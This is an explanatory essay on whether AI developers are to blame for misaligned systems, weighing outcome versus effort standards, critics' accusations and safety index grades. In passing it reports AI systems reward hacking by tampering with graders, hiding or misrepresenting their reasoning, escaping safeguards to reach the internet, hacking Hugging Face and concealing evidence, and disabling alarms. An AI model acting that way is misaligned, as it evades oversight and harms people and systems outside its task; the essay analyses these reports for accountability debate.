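# Are AI developers to blame for failed alignment, or for failing to try?

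## What holding an AI developer responsible means

AI alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, within limits those developers would endorse. Responsibility for alignment falls mainly on frontier developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which train the most capable general AI models. Their products include chatbots and, increasingly, agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without a person supervising each step. People disagree about whether the developer is to blame if such a system acts against its developers' intentions and someone is harmed as a result. People also ask this before any harm has occurred, because some of those who build these systems say openly that they are not certain to succeed.

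The uncertainty starts with how developers make the systems. Engineers run a training process that adjusts a model until it scores well on examples and tasks, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and a model can score well without doing what its developers wanted. In reward hacking, for instance, a model tampers with the software that grades its work instead of solving the problem. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem că modelele*, a Romanian account of an investigation by the news site Axios, reports that Anthropic discarded three days of training of its model Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 after researchers found unwanted behaviour. A later internal review flagged problems in more than a tenth of the model's active training environments. Checking a model after training is also hard. Researchers can read the intermediate reasoning a model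 writes before it acts, but according to the same account, some unreleased models are getting better at hiding that reasoning or producing misleading explanations. Good test results are therefore evidence of alignment but not a guarantee of it.

The companies do not claim to know how to align superintelligent systems, meaning systems more intelligent than the smartest humans. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them robustly, and that this needs more technical work (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said more bluntly in an interview that "we don't yet know how to safely control them" (quoted in WVIA, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*).

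### Four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" can describe several relations between a developer and a harm, and people on opposite sides of an argument often mean different ones. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish four of them: causing a harm, deserving blame for it, being liable for it, and having a duty to prevent it.

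The simplest sense of responsibility is causing a harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source software. OpenAI had built those agents and was running them, so it was a cause of the break-in, whether or not it was at fault. It need not have been the only cause or the main one. Porter and colleagues ask whether an actor's contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of some substance into a lake, and two doses are enough to poison it. The lake would have been poisoned without any one of them. But each dose is a necessary part of a pair that suffices, so all three people count as causes under this test.

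Blameworthiness means deserving moral criticism for an act or an omission. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona. Porter and colleagues argue that the company may share the fault because it failed to build enough protection into the vehicle or instil a good safety culture. Only the safety driver, whose job was to step in, was held criminally liable. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit. The person nearest an accident can be punished while people whose earlier decisions mattered as much or more are not.

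Liability is a duty to compensate or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral blame. Lima and Cha (2020), in *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, cite Volvo's promise to accept full liability for its self-driving cars. Volvo made that promise in advance, so it cannot depend on a finding of fault in any particular crash. Philosophers disagree about whether moral liability requires blame. Van de Poel and Sand report that Hart tied it to blame, while Tony Honoré thought causing the harm could sometimes be enough. In law, a claim for damages does require that harm has occurred.

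A duty to prevent harm is forward-looking, so it applies before anyone knows how things will turn out. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires producers of high-risk systems to assess whether those systems meet its requirements before deployment. A moral duty of this kind is usually less specific. The political theorist Robert Goodin, whom van de Poel and Sand follow, describes it as "seeing to it" that something happens, which means satisfying oneself that a process is under way that will bring the result about, checking on it from time to time, and changing it when it no longer looks likely to succeed. The director of a bus company fulfills the duty to keep passengers safe by hiring qualified drivers and having the vehicles inspected, even if a storm then causes an accident and passengers are hurt. A director who neglects all of this has failed in that duty, even if the passengers arrive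 unharmed.

Van de Poel and Sand propose that others can fairly assign someone a duty to bring about a result only if that person knows at least one feasible way to do so. Nobody can confidently identify a feasible way to align very capable AI systems, so it would be odd to say that a developer has a duty to guarantee alignment. It can still have a duty to test and monitor its systems and to hold back a doubtful one, because it knows how to do these things. A developer may also have taken on a duty that others could not fairly have assigned to it. People sometimes commit themselves to a result they do not yet control. Van de Poel and Sand compare such commitments to promises, which people should not make if they cannot keep them, and think them reasonable when people have good grounds to expect that they can gain control of the result. Those who make such a commitment are then obliged to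 gain that control.

### When blame is fair

Blame has the most demanding conditions of the four senses. Lima and Cha list five: moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. Other lists are shorter or divide the conditions differently, but most include some version of these.

An agent must be able to act for reasons and answer for the result. On the prevailing view, AI systems do not qualify but companies do, though philosophers dispute whether a company is an agent in its own right or only through its members. Starting with the company is practical because harm caused by software can be hard to blame on one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, contributing to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate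 testing, overconfidence and poor follow-up of accident reports all contributed. The analysts who reconstructed the accidents found it hard to blame a single person, and many more people work on a frontier model.

The causal condition described earlier rules out few developers, because a developer is nearly always among the causes of what its system does.

Developers' limited control over alignment further narrows what they can be blamed for. Van de Poel and Sand endorse the principle that people are blameworthy only for things within their control. A developer cannot control whether its model has a flaw that no known test would detect, but it can decide how long to look for flaws, when to release the model, and whether to train it at all. Recent events make it hard to argue that developers cannot make these choices. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models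 in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports both decisions, along with OpenAI's remark that the pause hurt its competitive position. Competitive pressure may make such a choice harder, but OpenAI was still able to make it.

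A developer's most promising excuse seems at first to be ignorance, since machine learning produces behaviour that nobody predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a programmer who released an experimental "worm", a program that copies itself, on the early internet and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he expected. Few people had encountered a worm then, and the philosopher of technology Batya Friedman asked whether he had been negligent. Nobody would accept the excuse today, because everyone in the field knows what worms do. Frontier developers seem closer to a programmer who released a worm today. They may be unable to say which failure will occur, or when, but they have warned the public about this kind of failure.

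The last condition is wrongdoing. A person can knowingly and freely cause harm without doing anything wrong, so blame also requires, as Porter and colleagues put it, falling short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people owe one another. The two shortfalls that matter most for developers are what the law calls recklessness and negligence. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have drawn on for their criminal law, defines both by reference to a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". A person is reckless if they consciously disregard such a risk, and negligent if they should be aware of it but are not. In either case, the lapse must be a gross deviation from the conduct or care expected of a law-abiding or reasonable person in that situation. Civil law and everyday morality set a lower standard for negligence, requiring only a failure to take reasonable care,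 whether or not the person noticed the risk.

Suppose a company's testers report that its agents keep trying to leave their test environment, and the managers release the product anyway. If the risk was unjustifiable, releasing it was reckless. If the managers had never asked for the tests, releasing it would look more like negligence.

Definitions of recklessness differ, and the differences can decide a case. Devitt (2022), writing about military AI, calls an action reckless when a person can foresee harm but does nothing to prevent it. Taken literally, this definition would clear any developer with a safety team, however small. The *Model Penal Code* is stricter, because a token precaution can leave a substantial and unjustifiable risk in place. But the requirement that the risk be unjustifiable also helps developers. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains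 a provision based on the same wording, says that someone who serves a proper purpose, such as a surgeon, may create even a substantial risk without being reckless. A developer that knows of a danger is therefore reckless only if it also lacks a sufficient reason to take the risk.

### Four companies

Four invented companies, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, make it easier to see which of these considerations a given accusation depends on. They train systems of about the same capability at the same time and have access to the same published research.

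Suppose two AI developers, Alder and Birch, take identical precautions. Both look for signs of misalignment, postpone release when they find any, and keep monitoring their systems afterwards. Alder's system behaves as intended, but Birch's has a flaw that no available test could have revealed. Some months after release, Birch's system breaks into a hospital's computers and disables them, and patients are hurt.

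Cedar and Dogwood are equally careless. They skip most of the tests and overrule employees who object. Cedar's system happens to turn out well. A flaw that the skipped tests would have caught causes Dogwood's system to harm another hospital in the same way Birch's harmed the first.

A developer is to blame under an outcome standard if its system turns out misaligned and does harm. Under an effort standard, it is to blame if it did less than it should have to prevent that.

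| Company | Effort | Outcome | Outcome standard | Effort standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Careful | System behaves as intended | Not to blame | Not to blame |
| Birch | Careful | Harm | To blame | Not to blame |
| Cedar | Careless | System behaves as intended | Not to blame | To blame |
| Dogwood | Careless | Harm | To blame | To blame |

The two standards differ on Birch and Cedar. Dogwood is to blame under both, but for different things. It is as blameworthy as Birch under the outcome standard, and as blameworthy as Cedar under the effort standard. Many people will feel that Dogwood is worse than either Birch or Cedar, a puzzle philosophers call moral luck.

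Distinguishing the senses of "responsible" resolves some of the disagreement. Birch caused the injuries and may have to pay for them, at least under a rule that does not depend on fault. But it also did what its duty required, as the bus company's director did before the storm. "Birch is responsible" and "Birch did nothing wrong" can therefore both be true. Cedar has injured nobody and has no damages to pay, but it neglected its duty. There is still a real dispute about blame, and here the control condition favours the effort standard, because Birch could have changed the result only by not building or not releasing the system.

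The two standards also differ in when people can apply them. An outcome standard applies only once the outcome is known, so developers, regulators and employees cannot use it to decide what to object to now. For the worst harm that people in the field fear, the death of everyone, it would come too late to be useful. An effort standard applies from the first day of the project, but somebody has to decide how much care is enough, and outsiders have to be able to find out how much the company took.

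Alder meets both standards, but on the day of release it was in the same position as Birch. Each company had done all that its tests allowed, and each was exposing hospitals and patients, who had no say, to a chance of harm that it could not rule out. An effort standard measures how well a company managed the risk after deciding to create it, and an outcome standard records whether harm resulted. Neither standard covers whether any of the four companies, including Alder, should have created the risk in the first place, given its size, its purpose and the people who would bear it.

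## The accusations critics make and what each assumes

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, adding that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

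Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints both men's posts. Hubinger agreed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that the company still lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. In a second post, he said he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors.

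When Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here," he was agreeing that developers fear the technology, not that Anthropic behaves irresponsibly. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla*, a Turkish news report, notes that he was quoting the one post in which Coxon described what developers believe. Hubinger's 10% is also a personal estimate, not a company forecast.

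The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that Coxon did not call the safety work at either company fake. The article says he called that work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but this is a paraphrase, and his thread does not use the word "inadequate". In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he also told Wired that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI.

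He objected to the decision to race. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, and so believe they must build the technology themselves. He thought a private company should not take that gamble, and that hurrying to solve alignment "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

Commentators have used this exchange, and earlier statements like it, to support four accusations: that nobody should be building such systems, that developers are not trying hard enough to make them safe, that developers are trying but have no adequate plan, and that their professed fear is marketing. Each depends on different facts, so rebutting one may not rebut the others.

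### "Nobody should be building this"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most sweeping accusation in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and the accompanying online answers to readers' questions. In one answer, *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they write that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. They add that even if it were possible, today's companies would almost certainly bungle it.

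Yudkowsky and Soares apply an outcome standard in advance because they think they already know the result. If they are right, how careful a company is makes no difference to how the project ends, and no company building superintelligence with present methods could be like Alder, the careful company whose system behaved as intended.

A method that reliably aligned a superintelligence would refute their technical claim. Nobody can safely test such a method on a superintelligence, because a failed test would be the catastrophe. The evidence has to come from theory or from weaker systems, and a method that works on a weaker system may not work on a much stronger one. The accusation would also be much weaker if present methods could not produce superintelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport takes that view of agents built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots.

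Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument that does not assume near-certain doom. They report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and argue that even a risk of that size should lead people to look for a third option besides never proceeding and charging ahead. This argument depends on a further premise about how large a risk a company may impose on everyone else. Someone who accepts Amodei's figure could still think the project permissible if the benefits were large enough or the alternatives worse.

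The developers' main reply, which Coxon reported and rejected, is that if the more careful companies stop, less careful ones will build the technology anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a company that feels forced to race should be begging world leaders to end the race. By September 2026 the companies were doing some of this. Gonzales reports that Anthropic has argued for legally enforceable ways for competitors to coordinate on developing and releasing powerful models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. But Nolan also reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. A company can consistently lobby for a collective halt and think that no company should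 halt alone, but critics who think every company should stop now will not accept the lobbying as a defence.

### "They are not trying hard enough"

Newport makes a narrower accusation in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He traces the danger to one kind of agent, which has hacking tools, runs on a model whose guardrails the developer has removed, faces few checks on what it may execute, and works unsupervised for long periods, sometimes days. He does not have the same worry about ordinary coding agents, and cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of records of their activity that found no high-severity incident. He says Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing the dangerous kind today with essentially no effect on their projected revenue.

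Newport applies an effort standard that counts restraint as well as research as alignment effort. A company that skips a precaution against a grave harm, when it would lose little by taking it, fails any reasonable version of that standard. The companies could refute him by showing that they would have lost a lot, or that they had a good reason for not taking the precaution. He gives no figures for the revenue at stake, and the companies hope to use long-running agents for much of their own research, so they may have more to lose than he supposes.

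They can also point out that some of the features Newport objects to are part of safety testing. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability, in which the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions. A company that never ran such tests would know less about what its models could do, and a critic could fairly call that negligent. This justifies the decision to test, but not how Anthropic ran the tests. Gonzales reports that somebody had mistakenly left the test environments connected to the open internet, and checking that connection is the sort of easy precaution Newport has in mind.

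How much effort is enough also depends on the comparison. Anthropic did well when Coxon compared it with OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such comparisons grade the company on a curve. In a normal industry, they argue, nobody would praise the restraint of a firm that endangered billions of people. They also complain that Anthropic has altered voluntary safety commitments at the last minute when it could not meet them. If true, this is better evidence of insufficient effort than any ranking, because the standard Anthropic missed was what it had said was necessary.

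Defenders also complain more generally that no amount of effort would satisfy these critics. This complaint came up in a long exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, in the comments on *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (Duvenaud, Benton and colleagues, including Hubinger, 2024). The paper presented tests of whether a model could undermine the people measuring and overseeing it. A reader asked what the leading companies' plan was, and found it hard to believe that so many people would work hard at something they thought futile.

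A critic who goes by Ben replied that this was not cynical enough. He wrote that the companies' leaders were making billions of dollars and that almost none of them had published a justification for risking everyone's lives. The reader pointed to the leaders' essays about the benefits of AI, the companies' safety plans and research papers, and a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods. Ben called all this "marginally good stuff" and nowhere near enough. The reader objected that one can call any amount of good work marginal, since "there aren't really any objective benchmarks for measuring it".

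The reader is right that no evidence can refute an accusation of "not enough" if the critic doesn't say what would be enough. Ben answered that a particular request can still be reasonable even if people can always ask for more. He said that people who grow rich by building machines they think might kill everyone should publicly debate a serious critic about why they are doing it and whether it will end well. The reader thought it was enough for somebody on the companies' side to answer the arguments, whether or not the chief executive took part.

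Ben's request is checkable, but a company could grant it without doing any more alignment work. He wanted a justification for the enterprise. The reader kept offering evidence of effort, which answers Newport's accusation but not Ben's. More safety papers would not have settled their disagreement, because Ben's objection was closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's.

### "They are trying, but they have no adequate plan"

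In the same exchange, the reader guessed that developers justify their work to themselves by saying that current models seem safe, that there is a plan for what comes next, and that success would bring something like utopia. Hubinger's posts of September 2026 support the claim about current models but contradict the one about a plan, at least for superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, added that the field has no dependable method of alignment and can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan reports. Yudkowsky and Soares had already called Anthropic's plans vague and poorly thought through, and after Hubinger's admission they no longer needed to persuade anyone that the problem was unsolved.

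The standard here is competence. Passengers have a grievance against a pilot who flies them into a storm she lacks the skill to handle, even if she is trying as hard as she can. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic is "trying its best" therefore does not answer this accusation. If anything, it makes matters worse, because a company already doing its best can't improve its chances by working harder and has to find a new approach.

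A company could refute the accusation with a plan specific enough for outsiders to check. The plan would set out what evidence would show that alignment was working at each stage, and what the company would do if that evidence did not appear.

Developers do have the outline of a plan. A commenter under *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* describes the usual version, in which engineers first use restrictions and monitoring to keep a model of roughly human ability from doing damage, even if it is misaligned. They then have it do alignment research and use the results to align its more capable successors. Nolan reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic hope more powerful models will work out how to make later ones safe.

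The scheme depends heavily on whether people can trust research done by a system that may be misaligned. Tests for sabotage are one way to try to find out. Another commenter describes how the scheme could fail even if the tests worked. A company might learn that its model was safe to use only with very expensive precautions, just as competitors were about to deploy a similar model without them. The outline does not say what the company should do then.

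Another reply is that nobody else has a plan either. Van de Poel and Sand argue that it is unfair to assign someone a duty to achieve a result that nobody knows how to achieve. If no pilot alive could fly through the storm, it makes little sense to blame this one for lacking the skill, and more sense to ask why she took off. One answer, suggested by Hubinger's remark that present models pose little risk, is that the companies are not yet in the storm and still have time to prepare or turn back. But he also wrote that recursive self-improvement is happening faster than Anthropic had thought, which leaves less time for either.

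### "Their fear is marketing"

The remaining accusation is that developers do not mean what they say. Salon argued in September 2026 that suggesting a company could build something capable of ending humanity flatters the company and attracts investors to an industry that has not found a way to make a profit. It noted that Anthropic warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in a post promoting new security measures, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned energy utilities about AI attacks on the grid while offering to sell them OpenAI products. Critics also suspect the companies of inviting regulation that would favour established firms, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

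Salon's article wrongly places Hubinger at OpenAI. It also says that Coxon accused Anthropic of ignoring the stakes, when he had written that its staff understood them well. These careless mistakes do not affect the article's point about commercial incentives, because that point is about the companies, but an incentive to exaggerate does not show that anyone exaggerated.

Salon judges developers by their sincerity, so evidence that they are really afraid would refute its accusation. The best evidence is what people do when they stand to lose something by giving the warning. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares, Axios reports, although he still holds shares in OpenAI. Nolan adds that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. In a 2022 survey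 of machine learning researchers, before the current boom, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Axios' reporters talked to dozens of insiders for months and found them increasingly frightened in private.

All this makes a coordinated pretence hard to believe, though it doesn't prove that every executive is sincere. Azeem Azhar, an AI investor and researcher quoted by SiliconANGLE, proposed a further test. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he thought a company that seriously believed in the danger would list it in its prospectus. Including extinction would prove little, because companies list remote risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, but leaving it out would be hard to explain.

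Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, makes a version of the accusation that is consistent with this evidence. She grants that there are plenty of true believers, but claims that their view became standard in the industry partly because it helps companies raise money and draws attention away from what they are choosing to do now. Sincere warnings can have both effects. Evidence that the warnings had hurt the companies, or had led people to examine the companies' present conduct more closely, would count against her claim. She offers a little such evidence herself when she says that the latest round of alarm has lawmakers talking seriously about regulation.

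### When the accusations conflict

If a developer convinces Salon that its fear is real, it strengthens Yudkowsky and Soares's case. They can then criticise the company for taking the risk without first proving that the danger exists, because the company already believes it does. Newport's essay makes this kind of criticism. He takes the employees at their word and says they are building what they believe to be a weapon of mass destruction, one they probably cannot keep from going off by accident. He doubts that the weapon exists, since he does not think agents of this kind could become superintelligent on their own, but he is angry at people who would go ahead while believing that it does.

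This matters for a charge of recklessness, which in the *Model Penal Code* requires a real risk as well as awareness of it. If Newport is right about the technology, the developers are not reckless about human extinction, even if their attitude is alarming. They could still be reckless about the lesser damage he expects from unsupervised agents. If Hubinger is right, the risk is real and they know about it, so their defence has to be that taking it is justified.

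Critics can still use both accusations as alternatives, arguing that developers are either misleading the public or gambling with it. Salon, for the sake of argument, takes Altman and Amodei at their word, then compares them to a man who releases the brakes of a cable car without knowing where the track leads. A third possibility is that a developer sincerely fears the technology but also believes that taking part makes a catastrophe less likely, which is roughly how Coxon describes his former colleagues at Anthropic. Such a person is not lying, and whether they are reckless depends on how good their reasons are for believing that taking part reduces the risk.

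The demand for more effort is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can succeed. Newport wants the companies to stop building one kind of agent and thinks their remaining products would be reasonably safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think a company that stopped building those agents but kept pursuing superintelligence by other modern methods would still be heading for catastrophe.

Coxon's comparison of his two employers shows how awkward the combination can be. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not deeply internalised what is at stake, while people at Anthropic have. Anthropic's staff therefore look more like people who knowingly take a risk, which is usually a worse fault than failing to notice one, as OpenAI's staff seem to have done. Yet he considers Anthropic much the more responsible company. These views are consistent, because knowing about a danger makes it worse to carry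 on exactly as before but also gives a company a reason to take more care, and Coxon thinks Anthropic has taken more.

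## What counts as trying to align an AI system

People deserve blame for failing to act only if they had a duty to act, could have acted, and had reason to expect that acting would help. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had a duty to supervise them and the means to do so. Almost everyone else had neither, so they aren't to blame for failing to stop the attack.

A precaution can be worth taking even if it might not work, just as people should fit smoke alarms even though some fail. In a New York Times essay reprinted by DT Next, a former OpenAI safety worker lists precautions that any AI company could take today without waiting for its rivals. Companies could keep records of their models' behaviour that a model cannot alter without leaving a trace, stop models from switching off their own alarms, and decide in advance which incidents call for outside investigators.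 The writer concedes that such controls are not foolproof. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had hidden evidence of cheating, so a developer has good reason to expect better records to help. The fact that alignment is unsolved does not excuse a developer for failing to keep them.

Inability excuses a developer's failure to align a superintelligent system, but it may not excuse a failure to look for a method. Developers also cannot escape blame by making themselves unable to act. A company that leaves two days for safety tests before a launch cannot use lack of time as an excuse, because it chose the launch date.

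### From no attempt to an adequate one

For example, a developer makes no attempt to find out whether an agent will break out of its test environment if nobody runs a test. The attempt is token if somebody spends an afternoon on a test the agent is bound to pass, so that the launch documents can mention testing. It is sincere but incompetent if a team works for months but only asks the agent whether it would break out, and believes the answer. It is adequate if a team uses the best methods available, gives the agent real opportunities to escape, and leaves time to act on the result. A team that does all this can still miss the flaw, as Birch did.

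A token attempt to align an AI system can be worse than none. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) warn in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that some alignment work creates a false sense of security, so that people skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. A team that takes an agent's word that it is aligned is at fault if it could have learned from published research that this is poor evidence. If nobody yet knows a better test, the team is not incompetent, though its method is limited.

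One way to tell whether a safety test was a sincere attempt or a token one is to ask what the company would have done if the model had failed. If the company would have launched it on the same day anyway, the test was not an attempt to prevent harm.

People inside the company may not notice the difference between trying to align a system and trying to have tried. Yudkowsky's *Trying to Try* (2008) contrasts someone who tries to flip a switch with someone who tries to "try to flip" it. The first looks for the plan most likely to work, while the second settles for a plan that might. Someone who only wants to have tried to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket. If they had just one dollar left after lunch, they can even say that they used everything available. Yudkowsky argues that people count as "available" only what they don't mind spending. A safety team may likewise do everything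 possible in the three weeks before a launch, and the company may sincerely call this its best, even though the company itself chose the launch date.

Yudkowsky advises people to ask what needs to be done instead of what they can do, and ends with "Win, or fail. There is no best." This may be good advice for someone who wants to succeed, but it would be a harsh standard of blame, because it treats Birch, which took every precaution, like Dogwood, which took almost none. Commenters on his essay defended ordinary trying. One had tried to become a historian and then a mathematician, and thought it would have been foolish to give up sleep for the career that failed. That defence suits goals a person can safely miss, and alignment is not one of them if the developers' own fears are right. Another commenter, an engineer, sometimes tries a plan he expects to fail in order to record how it fails.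 An alignment test of this kind is a real attempt if the failure hurts nobody and the developer uses what it learns.

### Measuring effort

Outsiders cannot observe motives, so they look at money, staff and delays, and at whether a company keeps its promises and lets other people check its work.

Spending is the easiest of these to count and probably the easiest to inflate. As Guest and colleagues point out, alignment work also makes products more useful, so developers would pay for much of it even if they did not care about safety. They give the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI first trained to be as helpful as possible. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, this early version suggested assassinating named leading figures in the field. Before releasing the model, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests. Both rounds of training could appear in a budget as alignment, but only the second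 made the model safer in this respect. Low spending can also make a company look worse than it is. A cheap fix to a test environment may prevent more harm than a large research team, and a company with a modest system may need to spend less.

Delay is harder to fake, because a company that stops training loses time to its rivals whatever its motives. OpenAI's pause of September 2026 and Anthropic's postponement of its next model are the clearest cases. Anthropic lost much less time when it discarded three days of training in February.

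These decisions show that the companies are willing to give something up, but not that they had been careful enough beforehand. OpenAI paused after one of its models got around its safeguards. The former OpenAI employee writes that the company had also failed to respond adequately to three separate warnings about the July attack. A delay is worth more if the company uses it to fix what went wrong, though outsiders can seldom confirm that it has.

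Some delays are imposed on AI companies rather than chosen by them. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, describes two cases involving Anthropic. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. In June 2026 it publicly released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, but the US Commerce Department ordered the model suspended within days. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos but not to suspend Fable 5, so judging its restraint only by how long each model was off the market would give it too much credit.

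A company gives up nothing when it offers to pause later. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three would stop only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. The companies have not defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

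A company's promises are useful evidence of whether it is trying when keeping them requires a sacrifice. By 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement for it. A company can avoid breaking promises by making few of them or keeping them vague. The institute's reviewers complain, for instance, that xAI has no procedure connecting a breach of its danger thresholds to a decision about release, which makes it hard for xAI to break its word. A company that changes a pledge may be correcting a bad rule, but the change is more suspicious if it comes just as the old rule is about to constrain the company.

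Outside checks solve part of this problem, but the company usually decides what the outsiders may see. OpenAI asked staff of two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and it published their findings. The former employee credits OpenAI for this but says it limited the scope so much that important questions remain unanswered. Openness also makes a company look worse than its less open rivals. The former employee says that Anthropic and Meta found hacking incidents of their own only after OpenAI's became public, and that they have disclosed far fewer details. A reader who judged the three companies by how much they had published about their failures would probably rank OpenAI last, partly because it disclosed more.

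### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute combines many of these measures. For its July 2026 index, seven experts in AI research and governance graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas:

- risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers before release
- current harms, which includes safety benchmarks, past incidents and military use
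- safety frameworks, the companies' written procedures for identifying and managing severe risks
- existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future systems, monitoring of models inside the company, and safety research
- governance and accountability, which includes protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing, which includes incident reports and lobbying on safety laws

The reviewers graded against fixed standards instead of ranking the companies, and the institute averaged their marks.

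| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | F |
| xAI | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The former OpenAI employee's nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, made its own assessment of frontier companies and also gave nobody more than a C-plus.

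Companies had already received low marks for existential safety in the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). None scored above D for its planning, although the companies said they would build AI as capable as humans within the decade. Reviewers for the December edition (2025) found that companies still lacked independent oversight and measurable danger thresholds. These gaps are better grounds for blame than not having solved alignment, because companies know how to appoint an independent overseer or set a measurable threshold.

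The grades are only a rough measure of effort. The institute relies mostly on public documents and a survey, which only five of the nine companies returned. It says it cannot verify companies' claims and has difficulty telling a secretive company from a careless one. Returning the survey is also one of the 37 indicators. The marks for current harms depend partly on how models behave, so a developer that tried hard but was unlucky would lose marks. The reviewers saw evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so neither the attack on Hugging Face nor OpenAI's September pause affected the grades.

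An F for DeepSeek or Mistral therefore shows that the company has given outsiders very little reason to trust it. That is a failing, because its products could hurt outsiders, but the grade is weaker evidence that nobody there is trying.

### Scoring effort by the odds of survival

None of these measures shows how much safer anyone has become. In 2022 Yudkowsky, who by then thought humanity's chances of surviving AI were close to zero, proposed judging projects by exactly that. He would score a project by how much it raises the logarithm of the odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and a project that raises the probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁ earns

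log₂ [ *p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀) ] bits.

Doubling the odds counts as one bit. Going from 1% to 2% changes the odds from 1/99 to 2/98, which multiplies them by 2.02 and counts as about 1.01 bits. Going from 50% to 51% changes the odds from 1 to 51/49, which multiplies them by only 1.04 and counts as about 0.06 bits.

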